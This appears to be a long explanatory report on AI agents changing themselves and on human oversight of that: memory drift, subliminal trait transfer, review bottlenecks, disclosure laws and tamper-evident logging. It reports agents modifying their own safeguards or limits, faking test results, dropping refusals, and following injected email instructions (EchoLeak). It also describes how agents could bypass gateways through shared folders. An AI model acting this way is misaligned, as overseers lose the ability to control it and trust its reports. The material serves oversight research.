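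Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger change in a coding agent, whose refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after three rounds of distilling strategies from its past work. They also gave leading models invented histories in which certain actions had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of 40 hand-made cases, some of these models repeated such an action against the interests of the user or the business. For example, a customer-service agent might offer refunds that nobody had requested. Agents also wrote, saved and later reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases.

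Memory is easier to repair than weights because, as *RADE* (2026) points out, an operator can correct or delete a memory item without retraining the model. An operator can also test the agent with its accumulated memory in place, or freeze the memory between reviews. But deletion helps only if someone can find the item responsible, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiments no single note was at fault. Adding notes about refusals restored some caution but also made the agents refuse harmless requests. Memory may also get harder to inspect. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines memory architectures among other sources of oversight and concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode.

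### Outputs that become training data

A model's output can affect other models if a developer trains them on it. Developers often do this deliberately because training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" is a cheap way to make a good small model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that the student can also pick up traits that don't appear in the data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

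van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that was not purely numerical, trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining examples and asked the student for its favourite animal. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. The first student named the teacher's animal more often, as Cloud and colleagues had found, though for a few animals the effect went the other way. The strongest results came from politicians. In one case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control.

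Inspecting the numbers would not have helped much. A simple classifier the researchers trained to tell a trait teacher's numbers from a control teacher's scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. But the effect was uneven, and one of their three models, Ministral 8B, showed almost none.

The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it appeared only with LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. It disappeared when training adjusted all the weights. The system prompt also mattered. A student that had acquired a liking for wolves named them in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training. With no system prompt, it named them in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% before training.

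Choosing a teacher from another model family weakens the effect but doesn't reliably prevent it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher named the target animal in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57 to 80% for a Qwen student. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports stronger transfer for a different trait, a false identity that a Qwen teacher was told to adopt. All five identities tested passed to a Gemma student. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can pass through grades as well as text, again less strongly between families.

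None of this bypasses the approved process, since a developer has to decide to train on the data. The danger is that the developer approves the data without being able to see which traits it carries. Testing the student model is more promising than inspecting the data, but testers have to think of the right trait to test for. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) offers some reassurance. It followed seven traits through successive generations of models and found that they usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing deteriorated. In Cloud and colleagues' method, people plant the trait, so the method does not show that a model could choose what to pass on.

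### Persuading the people who approve changes

An agent can get around the barrier through the approved process, because people decide which changes to accept. If the agent is allowed to propose changes, it can also argue for them, and reviewers who are persuaded can legitimately approve them. This doesn't require deception. A reviewer who has accepted 200 useful changes to the billing agent is likely to read the next one less carefully, whether or not the agent has goals of its own.

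It helps to require several approvers for a change, as the Guillotine design does, but they may all rely on the same explanation from the agent. It seems more important that they have evidence from other sources, especially tests that the agent neither wrote nor ran. A second model can also check the change, but if it has the same base model as the agent, it may miss the same problems.

### Why a program can know its own text without reading it

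A ban on reading code has a limit of its own, which follows from a theorem. Programmers have long amused themselves by writing programs that print their own text without opening any file. At first this looks impossible, since a program that contained a full copy of itself would have to contain a copy of the copy, and so on. The solution is to use one piece of text twice, as this instruction does:

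*Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out all of it, including the quotation. A self-printing program works the same way. It stores half of its text as data and prints that data twice, once as instructions and once as data.

Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result in 1938, now called the recursion theorem. For any computable procedure Q that accepts the text of a program and some input y, there is a program p for which p(y) = Q(p, y). In other words, p produces what Q would produce if given p's own text and y. If Q just returns the text, p prints itself. Q could also count the lines in p or write an improved version of p. Some programs can therefore use their entire source code even when they are completely blocked from reading it.

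The theorem shows only that such programs exist. It doesn't imply that an ordinary program is one of them, or that any program has permission to overwrite its own file. The program p could print a better version of itself, but someone or something else would have to install it.

The theorem has even less practical effect for a neural network. A model and the program that runs it together form a computer program, so in principle some network could write out all its own weights. Ordinary training does not select for such a network. It adjusts the weights until the outputs score well, which does not require the network to store a readable copy of the weights. The model uses its weights in every calculation but cannot look up their values.

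The weights of open models such as Qwen and Gemma are public, so an agent built on one of them can download a copy if it has internet access and enough storage. Blocking its access to the local copy then doesn't stop it from getting the weights. The same applies to the code of open-source scaffolds. Agents can also explore the machine they run on. *MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024) tested agents on tasks that they could finish only by finding a settings file and raising a limit on themselves, such as the number of messages they could send. Only the most capable models of the time could do this, and none passed the hardest versions.

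Restricting what a system can read is most useful for information that is still secret and would help the system defeat a control, such as the weights of a closed model or the details of a tripwire.

### How well models know their own behaviour

A model might still know itself without access to its files. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this by asking models to predict their own behavior. For example, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure in each of many school and university subjects, and compared these rates with the model's predictions. A correlation of 1 between the two would mean that the model ranked the situations perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that its predictions were useless.

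Across nine evaluations, models' predictions of their own behaviour scored 0.04 when they saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" scored 0.28, so asking about themselves added nothing. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, scoring 0.35. Frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) showed no detectable advantage in knowing themselves. The only consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they reported less harmful behaviour than they did for AI agents in general. Reviewers should therefore give little weight to an agent's answer about how a proposed change will affect it.

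Other evidence is more favourable to the idea that models have privileged self-access. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests introspection by planting a concept in a model's internal activity and checking whether its reports change, but warns that apparent introspection is often an illusion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed overall.

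Models seem to have some self-knowledge in their weights that they do not ordinarily report. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on to the weights that makes a model describe behaviours it learned in training. They tried it on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a troubling behaviour, and 50 described that behaviour correctly at least once. Because the add-on changes the weights, a system behind a working barrier could not give itself this ability.

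A system may learn more about itself from records than from introspection. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models' scores for predicting their own behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.19 when they saw their own results from related tests, while a different model that read the same results scored 0.28. The useful information was in the results, and any capable model could extract it. A developer who wants to limit what a system can learn about itself should therefore control access to its test results and logs as well as its source code. These experiments measure prediction, however, and a system might improve itself by trial and error without predicting its own behaviour well.

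### When the weights never stop changing

So far we have assumed that θ stays fixed between approved changes, as it does in most current language models. One reason it stays fixed is that training a model on new tasks often makes it worse at old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If researchers solve this problem, developers may release models that keep learning from use. Goemans and colleagues warn that such a model could start out safe and drift into unsafe behaviour, either because users feed it bad data or because it gradually loses its safety training.

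A ban on self-modification is hard to define when a system can change without access to its code. Shao and colleagues write one step of an agent's development as θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), where θ covers the agent's memory, tools and workflow as well as its model, τ is the record of what the agent did on a task, and r is the feedback. The agent's actions make up τ, so it takes part in every update just by doing its tasks. Banning every change to θ that the agent helps to cause would therefore forbid all learning from use. If the ban protected only the update rule f, it would permit any behaviour that f eventually leads to, including behaviour the developer would never have approved directly.

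Experiments have already shown this kind of drift. Shao and colleagues tested the safety of models that trained themselves on coding problems they had written, checking every 10 steps for 200 steps. The models became less safe as training went on, although nobody had tampered with the training procedure. A computer-use agent that chose its own training tasks lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

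Continual learning also undermines the tests used to approve a system. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats this loss of certification as the binding constraint on learning after release, because every benchmark result, security review and outside sign-off applies to one specific set of weights. After a single update, strictly speaking, those results no longer describe the model in use.

Several proposals try to restore fixed points at which people can decide whether to accept a change. *RADE* would store new information in memory first and move it into the weights only once it has proved stable, with tests around each update. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) proposes "governed continual release", in which every update must leave evidence for reviewers, pass set checks and remain reversible. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) applies similar controls to prompts, tool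 definitions, memory policies and the documents an agent can search, because agents also learn through these. The paper acknowledges that stricter checks slow useful improvements.

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) cites principles that the American, Canadian and British regulators issued in 2023 for "predetermined change control plans", in which the maker of a device that uses machine learning sets out its intended changes in advance. A similar rule for AI systems that keep learning could let the weights change within stated limits and require a new decision from a person whenever tests show that the system has exceeded them. Stating the limits is difficult because a general agent can drift in ways that nobody thought to measure, whereas a medical device does one job and its maker can measure how well it performs.

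## The cost of restricting access when AI writes the code

In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts the share in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. A developer that denied its AI systems all access to source code would have to stop using them to write code this way.

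The 80% figure is the share of lines of production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It leaves out scripts and experimental code, and the company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more with those included. It also covers all production code, so it doesn't show how much of the code that trains or surrounds Claude was written by Claude. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code. Claude Code is a scaffold, so an agent writes most of the program around it. Microsoft's chief executive put the company's share of AI-written code lower, at about 30%, but that figure is much older, from April 2025.

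Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

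Claude models made these ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff and agents carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. If both models tend to overrate Claude's role, the 26% figure is too high. The rise since February is probably more reliable, because a constant bias would have inflated both figures.

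*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) quotes a March 2026 post in which OpenAI acknowledged that its internal coding agents can "inspect the documentation and code of their safeguards" and may even try to modify them. Denying the agents write permission can make such an attempt fail, but it doesn't prevent detailed inspection, which Babcock and colleagues also wanted to rule out, at least for tripwires.

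### What a ban would forgo

A developer that barred AI from reading its code for safety reasons would miss some faults, possibly including faults in its safeguards. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they merge. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

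A ban on changing code would prevent more useful work. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic says it would not have happened without Claude. Agents are also good at speeding up training code. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so real training runs would speed up far less.

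Safety research would suffer too. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to find out how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Raj reports that in one week of July, safety work used about 12% of Anthropic's computing power for AI-driven research and development, compared with about 6% for all its AI research and development. If that week was typical, a ban on AI-driven research would affect safety work disproportionately.

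Clymer and colleagues offer a way to judge the total loss of productivity. They say that agents have automated "most internal research and engineering" at a laboratory once working without them would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. If staff produce m times as much with agents as without, giving up the agents reduces output by a fraction 1 − 1/m. Assuming that laying off half the staff halves output, the laboratory crosses this threshold when m is greater than 2.

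Estimates of m vary widely. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was 4, which would make the loss 75%. Anthropic believes the true value was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The best outside evidence is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a software company. Its main estimate was 1.46, a loss of about 32%. However, the study counted changes to code, and the company was not an AI laboratory.

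The gain from faster coding is also limited by the project's other stages, a principle called Amdahl's law. If coding takes 60% of a project's time and agents do it four times as fast, the whole project runs 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/4), or about 1.8, times as fast. Banning the agents would then slow the project by about 45%, which could be a smaller loss than laying off half the staff.

The developer would bear most of this loss, and its customers would wait longer for fixes. People who want AI development to slow down would count part of the loss as a benefit. The size of the loss depends heavily on how much code the ban covers. If it covered only the permission checks, the grading programs and the code that writes the logs, as the locked kernel of the Infinity Machine does, agents could still write almost everything else.

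### Falling behind alone

The usual objection to a full ban is that a developer who adopts it alone falls behind competitors who don't. Anthropic makes this argument about pausing development. It thinks slowing down to gain time would probably be good if it worked, but everyone could end up less safe if the least cautious developers used the time to catch up. It says a pause by one laboratory would change which developer leads and accomplish much less than a joint pause.

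Anthropic has an interest in this argument, which spares it from acting alone, but the competitive pressure is real. Clymer and colleagues, who include academics and staff of non-profit groups, also expect competition to push companies into delegating most software research to agents. The size of the penalty is less certain. A competitor with 1.46 times the output does in a year what takes the abstaining developer about a year and a half. That is a serious handicap in this industry, but computing power also limits the pace of AI research, and a ban on access would not reduce a developer's computing power.

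If every developer had to follow the same restriction, none would fall behind the others because of it. A law could require this within one country, and an agreement between governments could extend it to others. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. It also warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that earlier arms-control systems took decades to build.

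A ban on access would be even harder to verify from outside than a pause. A large training run uses a lot of electricity and many processors, while an agent with write permission on its own scaffold looks like any other agent. Inspectors would have to work inside the company and see its permission settings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could check a restriction at Anthropic, but companies would gain confidence in their competitors' compliance only if those competitors admitted evaluators too.

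Political support for a binding rule is weak in the United States. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown in September 2026, President Trump rejected new rules and called fears about AI's risks a hoax. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves.

Competition also discourages milder controls. Stanford Law School argues that a company that builds a self-improving system without adequate monitoring is making a rational economic decision, because monitoring is expensive and qualified people are hard to find. Requiring a person to approve the code agents write is much less burdensome than a ban, but it still takes reviewers' time, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to skimp on review.

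### Four safeguards that leave approval undefined

The 2024 red line depends on human approval, but Clymer and colleagues complained that nobody had settled what makes approval meaningful. For each of their four minimum safeguards, they set a level of AI capability by which developers should have it in place.

Two of the safeguards should be ready by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering, which is when m passes about 2 in the calculation above. One is a thorough understanding of how the developer trains and tests its systems, and the other is a set of tools for detecting agents that misuse computing power. Both have to withstand attempts by the agents to subvert them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

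Clymer and colleagues say the other two measures should be ready before AI agents can rapidly (for example, in one year) reach catastrophic capabilities, such as the ability to cause tens of millions of deaths, with little computing power and little human help. "Little computing power" means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, and "little human help" means a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. The first measure is for developers to quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that AI-accelerated research creates or worsens. The second is security that stops both well-funded attackers and AI systems from stealing critical software.

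None of the four forbids an agent to read or write its own code, and none defines approval, though the requirement to understand comes closest. Clymer and colleagues say that knowing the facts about how a model is developed is not enough, and that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. On this view, a person who approves a change because an AI reviewer found nothing wrong with it has not understood it. This standard was already hard to meet when they proposed it in April 2025. They described their two thresholds as nonbinding aids to communication and noted that most safety practices take over two years to prepare.

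### Review when output doubles

He and colleagues measured what happens to human approval when AI greatly increases the number of changes. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that other people can examine before it merges. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

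The company reached its target after ten months. By then, AI tools were writing about 90% of the changes.

| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median length of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

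Total changes rose 3.1-fold because the company also had more developers at work, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

The same growth at the billing company would reduce the time reviewers have for each change. Suppose, using invented starting figures, that 50 reviewers each spend ten hours a month reviewing and share 1,000 changes. They have 500 hours in total, or 30 minutes per change. After the growth that He and colleagues measured, 75 reviewers have 750 hours for 3,100 changes, or about 14 and a half minutes per change. The changes are also longer. Using the median lengths, the time per line falls from about 51 seconds to 14.

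Each reviewer would need 36 hours a month instead of ten to keep reading every line as carefully as before. If the company kept reviewers at ten hours a month and 30 minutes per change, they could cover only 1,500 of the 3,100 changes. At the company in the study, people did more reviews in total, but they reviewed a smaller share of the changes, and often less thoroughly. Late in the study period, that company also began to let software approve some changes automatically.

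The code didn't obviously get worse. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but acknowledge that such signals miss many defects. They are even less informative about safety, because nobody has a reason to reverse an agent's change that loosens a permission check if everything still works.

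This was one company with generous AI budgets, and its developers chose when to start using the tools. Other evidence points the same way, though less dramatically. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, and 77.8% reported having more changes to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

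The rate was much lower for contributors the study calls "fleet operators" (the term suggests people running many agents at once), falling below 30%. The group's rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference between them and other contributors. Public repositories are also an imperfect guide to what happens to the private code that trains frontier models.

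Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic too. One would expect this if reviewers are still doing their job properly, since a company can always remove the bottleneck by approving changes faster. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, decide in advance which changes may merge without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. An AI developer could use the same approach to reserve its most careful reviewers for changes to scaffolds, training code and permissions.

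### What developers have to disclose

Outsiders need to know how an AI laboratory uses its own models before they can judge whether approval there is meaningful. The models used internally are often more capable than any available to the public. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, and that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. Staff may also use versions without the usual safety filters.

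California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer sends a summary of its assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Stanford Law School, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, where this materially increases catastrophic risk.

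SB 53 thus requires developers to disclose some of what Clymer and colleagues wanted governments to learn. But it sets no minimum standard for safeguards. A developer must describe its plan and follow it, so even a plan that lets agents rewrite their own scaffolds could comply. New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more specific disclosures, but only from companies that have signed it. They must tell the European AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and describe their security measures.

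Anthropic voluntarily published its 26% figure, the number of agents at work on its most-used internal platform (about 30,000 at any time in August 2026), and some figures on how it monitors them. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company plans to publish such measurements regularly. These measurements show how much work agents do, but not what they have permission to change. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers' risk reports cover these permissions and each model's internal uses, and that developers write a new report whenever they start using a substantially more capable model internally.

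### Who may grant access and who may withdraw it

Carlucci and colleagues used methods from aviation and nuclear safety to examine who controls access. They described a typical frontier developer based on published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws, then checked whether each control had someone to operate it. The documents describe access controls, sandboxes and code review in some detail but often omit who is in charge of them.

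Four tasks had no named owner: maintaining the policy on access, assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries, reporting incidents, and deciding to pause or restrict a model. SB 53 already requires the risk assessments and summaries. The documents name an executive who can authorise temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete, but nobody who can reduce a model's use. Someone inside each company may well hold that power, and Carlucci and colleagues note that the gaps they found are in the public record and may not exist in practice. OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model in August 2026, which showed that it could withdraw access. But outsiders can't tell from the pause alone who had the authority to order it, or what would oblige that person to order the next one.

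The lack of an owner for the access policy may matter most in daily work. A sandbox enforces whatever policy it is given, and reviewers look at changes one at a time. An engineer might let the billing agent write to a settings folder for one urgent repair, and another might add a network address a month later. Each exception is sensible, but nobody is responsible for checking their combined effect. Carlucci and colleagues expect several controls to loosen together because the same pressure to save time affects them all. Review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows, and instructions written for one model remain in place for its more capable replacement.

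As agents write more of the tests and documentation, reviewers may also gradually come to regard the agents' blind spots as normal. Carlucci and colleagues had no access to operational data, so they could not establish whether any of this is happening. They propose that developers publish summary figures, such as the number of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity, and give an auditor the full data in confidence, including the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandboxes. An old exception that nobody can explain is fairly good evidence that nobody is responsible for withdrawing access.

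## How a complete and tamper-evident log is made

An auditor needs unaltered records to find out why an agent was given permission to write to a folder and what it has done there since. Ordinary software logs are adequate when nobody has a reason to tamper with them. A log used to check an AI agent has to remain trustworthy even if the agent, or a person who works with it, would benefit from altering it.

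### From a request to a stored entry

Suppose the billing agent has traced rounding errors on customer invoices to the tax module and asks to edit tax.py. The scaffold passes the request and the model's written reasoning to a gateway, a program that stands between the agent and everything it can act on.

The gateway numbers and timestamps the request and checks it against the agent's permissions. It then writes a first record before touching the file, so that a crash partway through can't leave an action unrecorded. The company requires a person to approve changes to the tax module, so the gateway holds the request until a reviewer decides. If the reviewer approves, the gateway makes the edit, saves copies of the file from before and after, and sends the finished entry to a log server where the agent has no account. An invented entry might look like this:

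| Field | Entry 2 |
|---|---|
| Time | Requested 14:32:07, carried out 14:41:55 |
| Agent and versions | Billing agent 3, scaffold build 118, model version as the vendor reports it |
| Input | Fault report 2291, contents of tax.py, two notes from memory |
| Written reasoning | The module stores money as binary fractions, so small amounts go missing. Convert every amount to an exact decimal. |
| Tool call and result | Edit tax.py: succeeded, 305 lines changed |
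| Messages to other agents | To the testing agent: please rerun the invoice tests |
| Files changed | tax.py, with copies from before and after |
| Human approval | M. Okafor, 14:41:52 |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and the companies using their agents keep complete inputs and outputs for every component by default, including the parts of the scaffold. A coding agent may fail to fix a bug because its scaffold didn't pass on all the error messages, but this would look like the model's mistake in a log of only the final edits. The paper also recommends recording each tool's state before, during and after use, and settings such as random seeds, which investigators need to rerun an incident. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for heads of information security, adds the safety filters in force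 and the name of anyone who changed the model.

The reasoning field can help distinguish between different causes of the same behaviour. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public information doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or recognised them and complied anyway. A developer would probably fix these two faults differently, and the model's written reasoning, if faithful, might show which one occurred.

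### Chaining the entries together

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and with a good function even a one-letter change produces a completely different one. To make a log tamper-evident, the log server calculates a hash for each new entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ e(i))

Here H is the hash function, e(i) is the new entry, h(i−1) is the previous hash, and ‖ joins them end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the server uses an agreed starting value, h(0). Because each hash goes into the next one, the latest hash depends on every entry in the log.

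Readers can check a toy version by hand. Each entry is just the number of lines the agent changed, written with three digits, H is the remainder after division by 97, and h(0) = 0. The agent changes 412 lines, then 305, then 268. Later, someone alters the second entry from 305 to 005 to make a large change look trivial, and an auditor recalculates the hashes from the beginning.

| Entry | Original calculation | Hash stored in the log | Auditor's calculation after the alteration |
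|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0412 gives 24 | 24 | 0412 gives 24 |
| 2 | 24305 gives 55 | 55 | 24005 gives 46 |
| 3 | 55268 gives 75 | 75 | 46268 gives 96 |

The check fails at the second entry, where the auditor calculates 46 but the log has 55. The forger could replace the stored 55 with 46, but then the check would fail at the third entry. If the forger also replaces the 75 with 96, the chain is consistent again, and the auditor can detect the forgery only if they know from another source that the last hash used to be 75. Extra entries don't help much, because a computer can recalculate even a very long chain quickly.

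The toy function is also far too weak for real use. Changing the second entry to 014 gives 24014, which leaves the same remainder as 24305, so the forger could hide 291 lines of changes without changing any hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs, and nobody has published two texts that produce the same one.

### Keeping the key and the latest hash out of reach

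The log server can make forgery harder by signing each hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. A forger who alters the second entry would then need valid signatures for the hashes 46 and 96.

Signing a log doesn't protect it if the agent can get the key, for instance from a settings file in its sandbox. The agent could then rewrite the log and sign it again, and checking the signatures wouldn't reveal the change. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose author is building a product for this purpose, recommends signing every action with a key the agent doesn't hold and storing the signed receipts where the agent can't reach them.

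Signatures don't reveal that the end of a log is missing. If someone deletes the third entry in the example, the first two still have correct hashes and valid signatures, so they form a valid shorter log. Only someone who knows that the log had reached 75 would notice. To make such deletions detectable, the server needs to send its latest hash and the number of entries to a separate place at regular intervals. If it does so once an hour, someone who controls both the server and the key can still rewrite anything up to an hour old.

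The company should keep a copy of the latest hash with an outside party if outsiders need to trust the log. Its administrators can edit files on machines they run, and a regulator may ask months later for proof that they didn't. The company can't prove this if it holds the log, the key and the only copy of the latest hash. The hash is a short code that doesn't disclose the log's entries, so it is easy to deposit with an auditor.

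A hash chain can expose damage to a log but can't undo it. Anyone who can delete the whole log can still destroy its contents, even if the auditor has the last hash, so the company also needs a second copy on storage that allows new entries but no changes to existing ones.

The company may also have to delete customers' personal data that the chain is supposed to preserve. One solution is to put only a hash of the sensitive text in the entry and store the text elsewhere. The company can then delete the text and still verify the chain, although nobody can read that part of the record any more.

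### An unaltered entry can still be false

If the key and the latest hash are safe, the chain proves that no entry has changed since its hash reached the separate place, but not that the entry was true. If the billing agent reported that all the invoice tests had passed when none had run, the server would hash that report like any other. A valid hash chain could also have contained the invented test results from the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment.

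The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard on logging from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". A hash chain provides neither, so a supplier that promises the integrity of its logs because it chains the entries may be promising only that they haven't changed.

Whether an entry is true depends mostly on who or what produced it. If the gateway starts the tests and stores their output, the entry records the results directly, but if the agent summarises the results, the entry records only what the agent reported. Keeping both and marking which is which is useful because a monitor should look for disagreements between them. In the example, the agent reported that the tests passed, but the gateway has no record of a test run.

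Written reasoning can't be checked in quite this way. The gateway can record exactly which words the model produced, but not whether they describe what led to the request.

### Completeness and unrecorded channels

A chain of log entries that covers only three of an agent's four actions is as valid as one that covers all four. Numbering the entries shows when someone has removed one from the middle, but an action that was never logged leaves no gap in the numbers.

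Agents that write their own logs leave things out for ordinary reasons. An agent asked to summarize its finished work may omit two failed attempts and a file it opened by mistake. A gateway avoids this because it carries out a request only if it records it. The locked kernel of Ganesan's Infinity Machine works on the same principle.

A gateway still records only what passes through it. If the billing agent asks to run a script that changes 300 files, the gateway records one command, so the company also needs a record from the operating system to capture the changes. Two agents may also communicate through a shared folder. If one saves a note there and the other opens it an hour later, the log contains two ordinary file operations and no message. A forgotten network address or a shared service can also let an agent bypass the gateway.

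A log may also miss relevant facts from before it began. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent whose log consists of screenshots. These may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

Accountants look for missing transactions by comparing a company's books with its bank statements, and a company can check an agent's log for missing entries in a similar way. The gateway saved a copy of tax.py after the edit. If the file is different when the agent next opens it, and no entry explains the difference, something changed it by another route. The company can also compare the number of model calls in its log with the number on the vendor's bill. These checks don't prove that a log is complete, since some channels may leave no trace in any of the records, but an omission would have to go undetected in several independent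 records instead of one.

It also helps to record things that should have happened and didn't. CEN's draft counts the absence of an expected change as an event. If the testing agent never answers the billing agent's message, the missing answer would count as an event.

### What a company can record when it rents its model

A company that rents a model over the internet can run its own gateway on its side of the connection. It may still never receive the model's raw reasoning, because the model produces that text on the vendor's server and the vendor decides how much of it to send back. Some vendors send a summary instead. They have a commercial reason to do so, because competitors could use the raw reasoning to train their own models. A company that receives a summary should label it as one in the log so that an investigator doesn't mistake it for the original.

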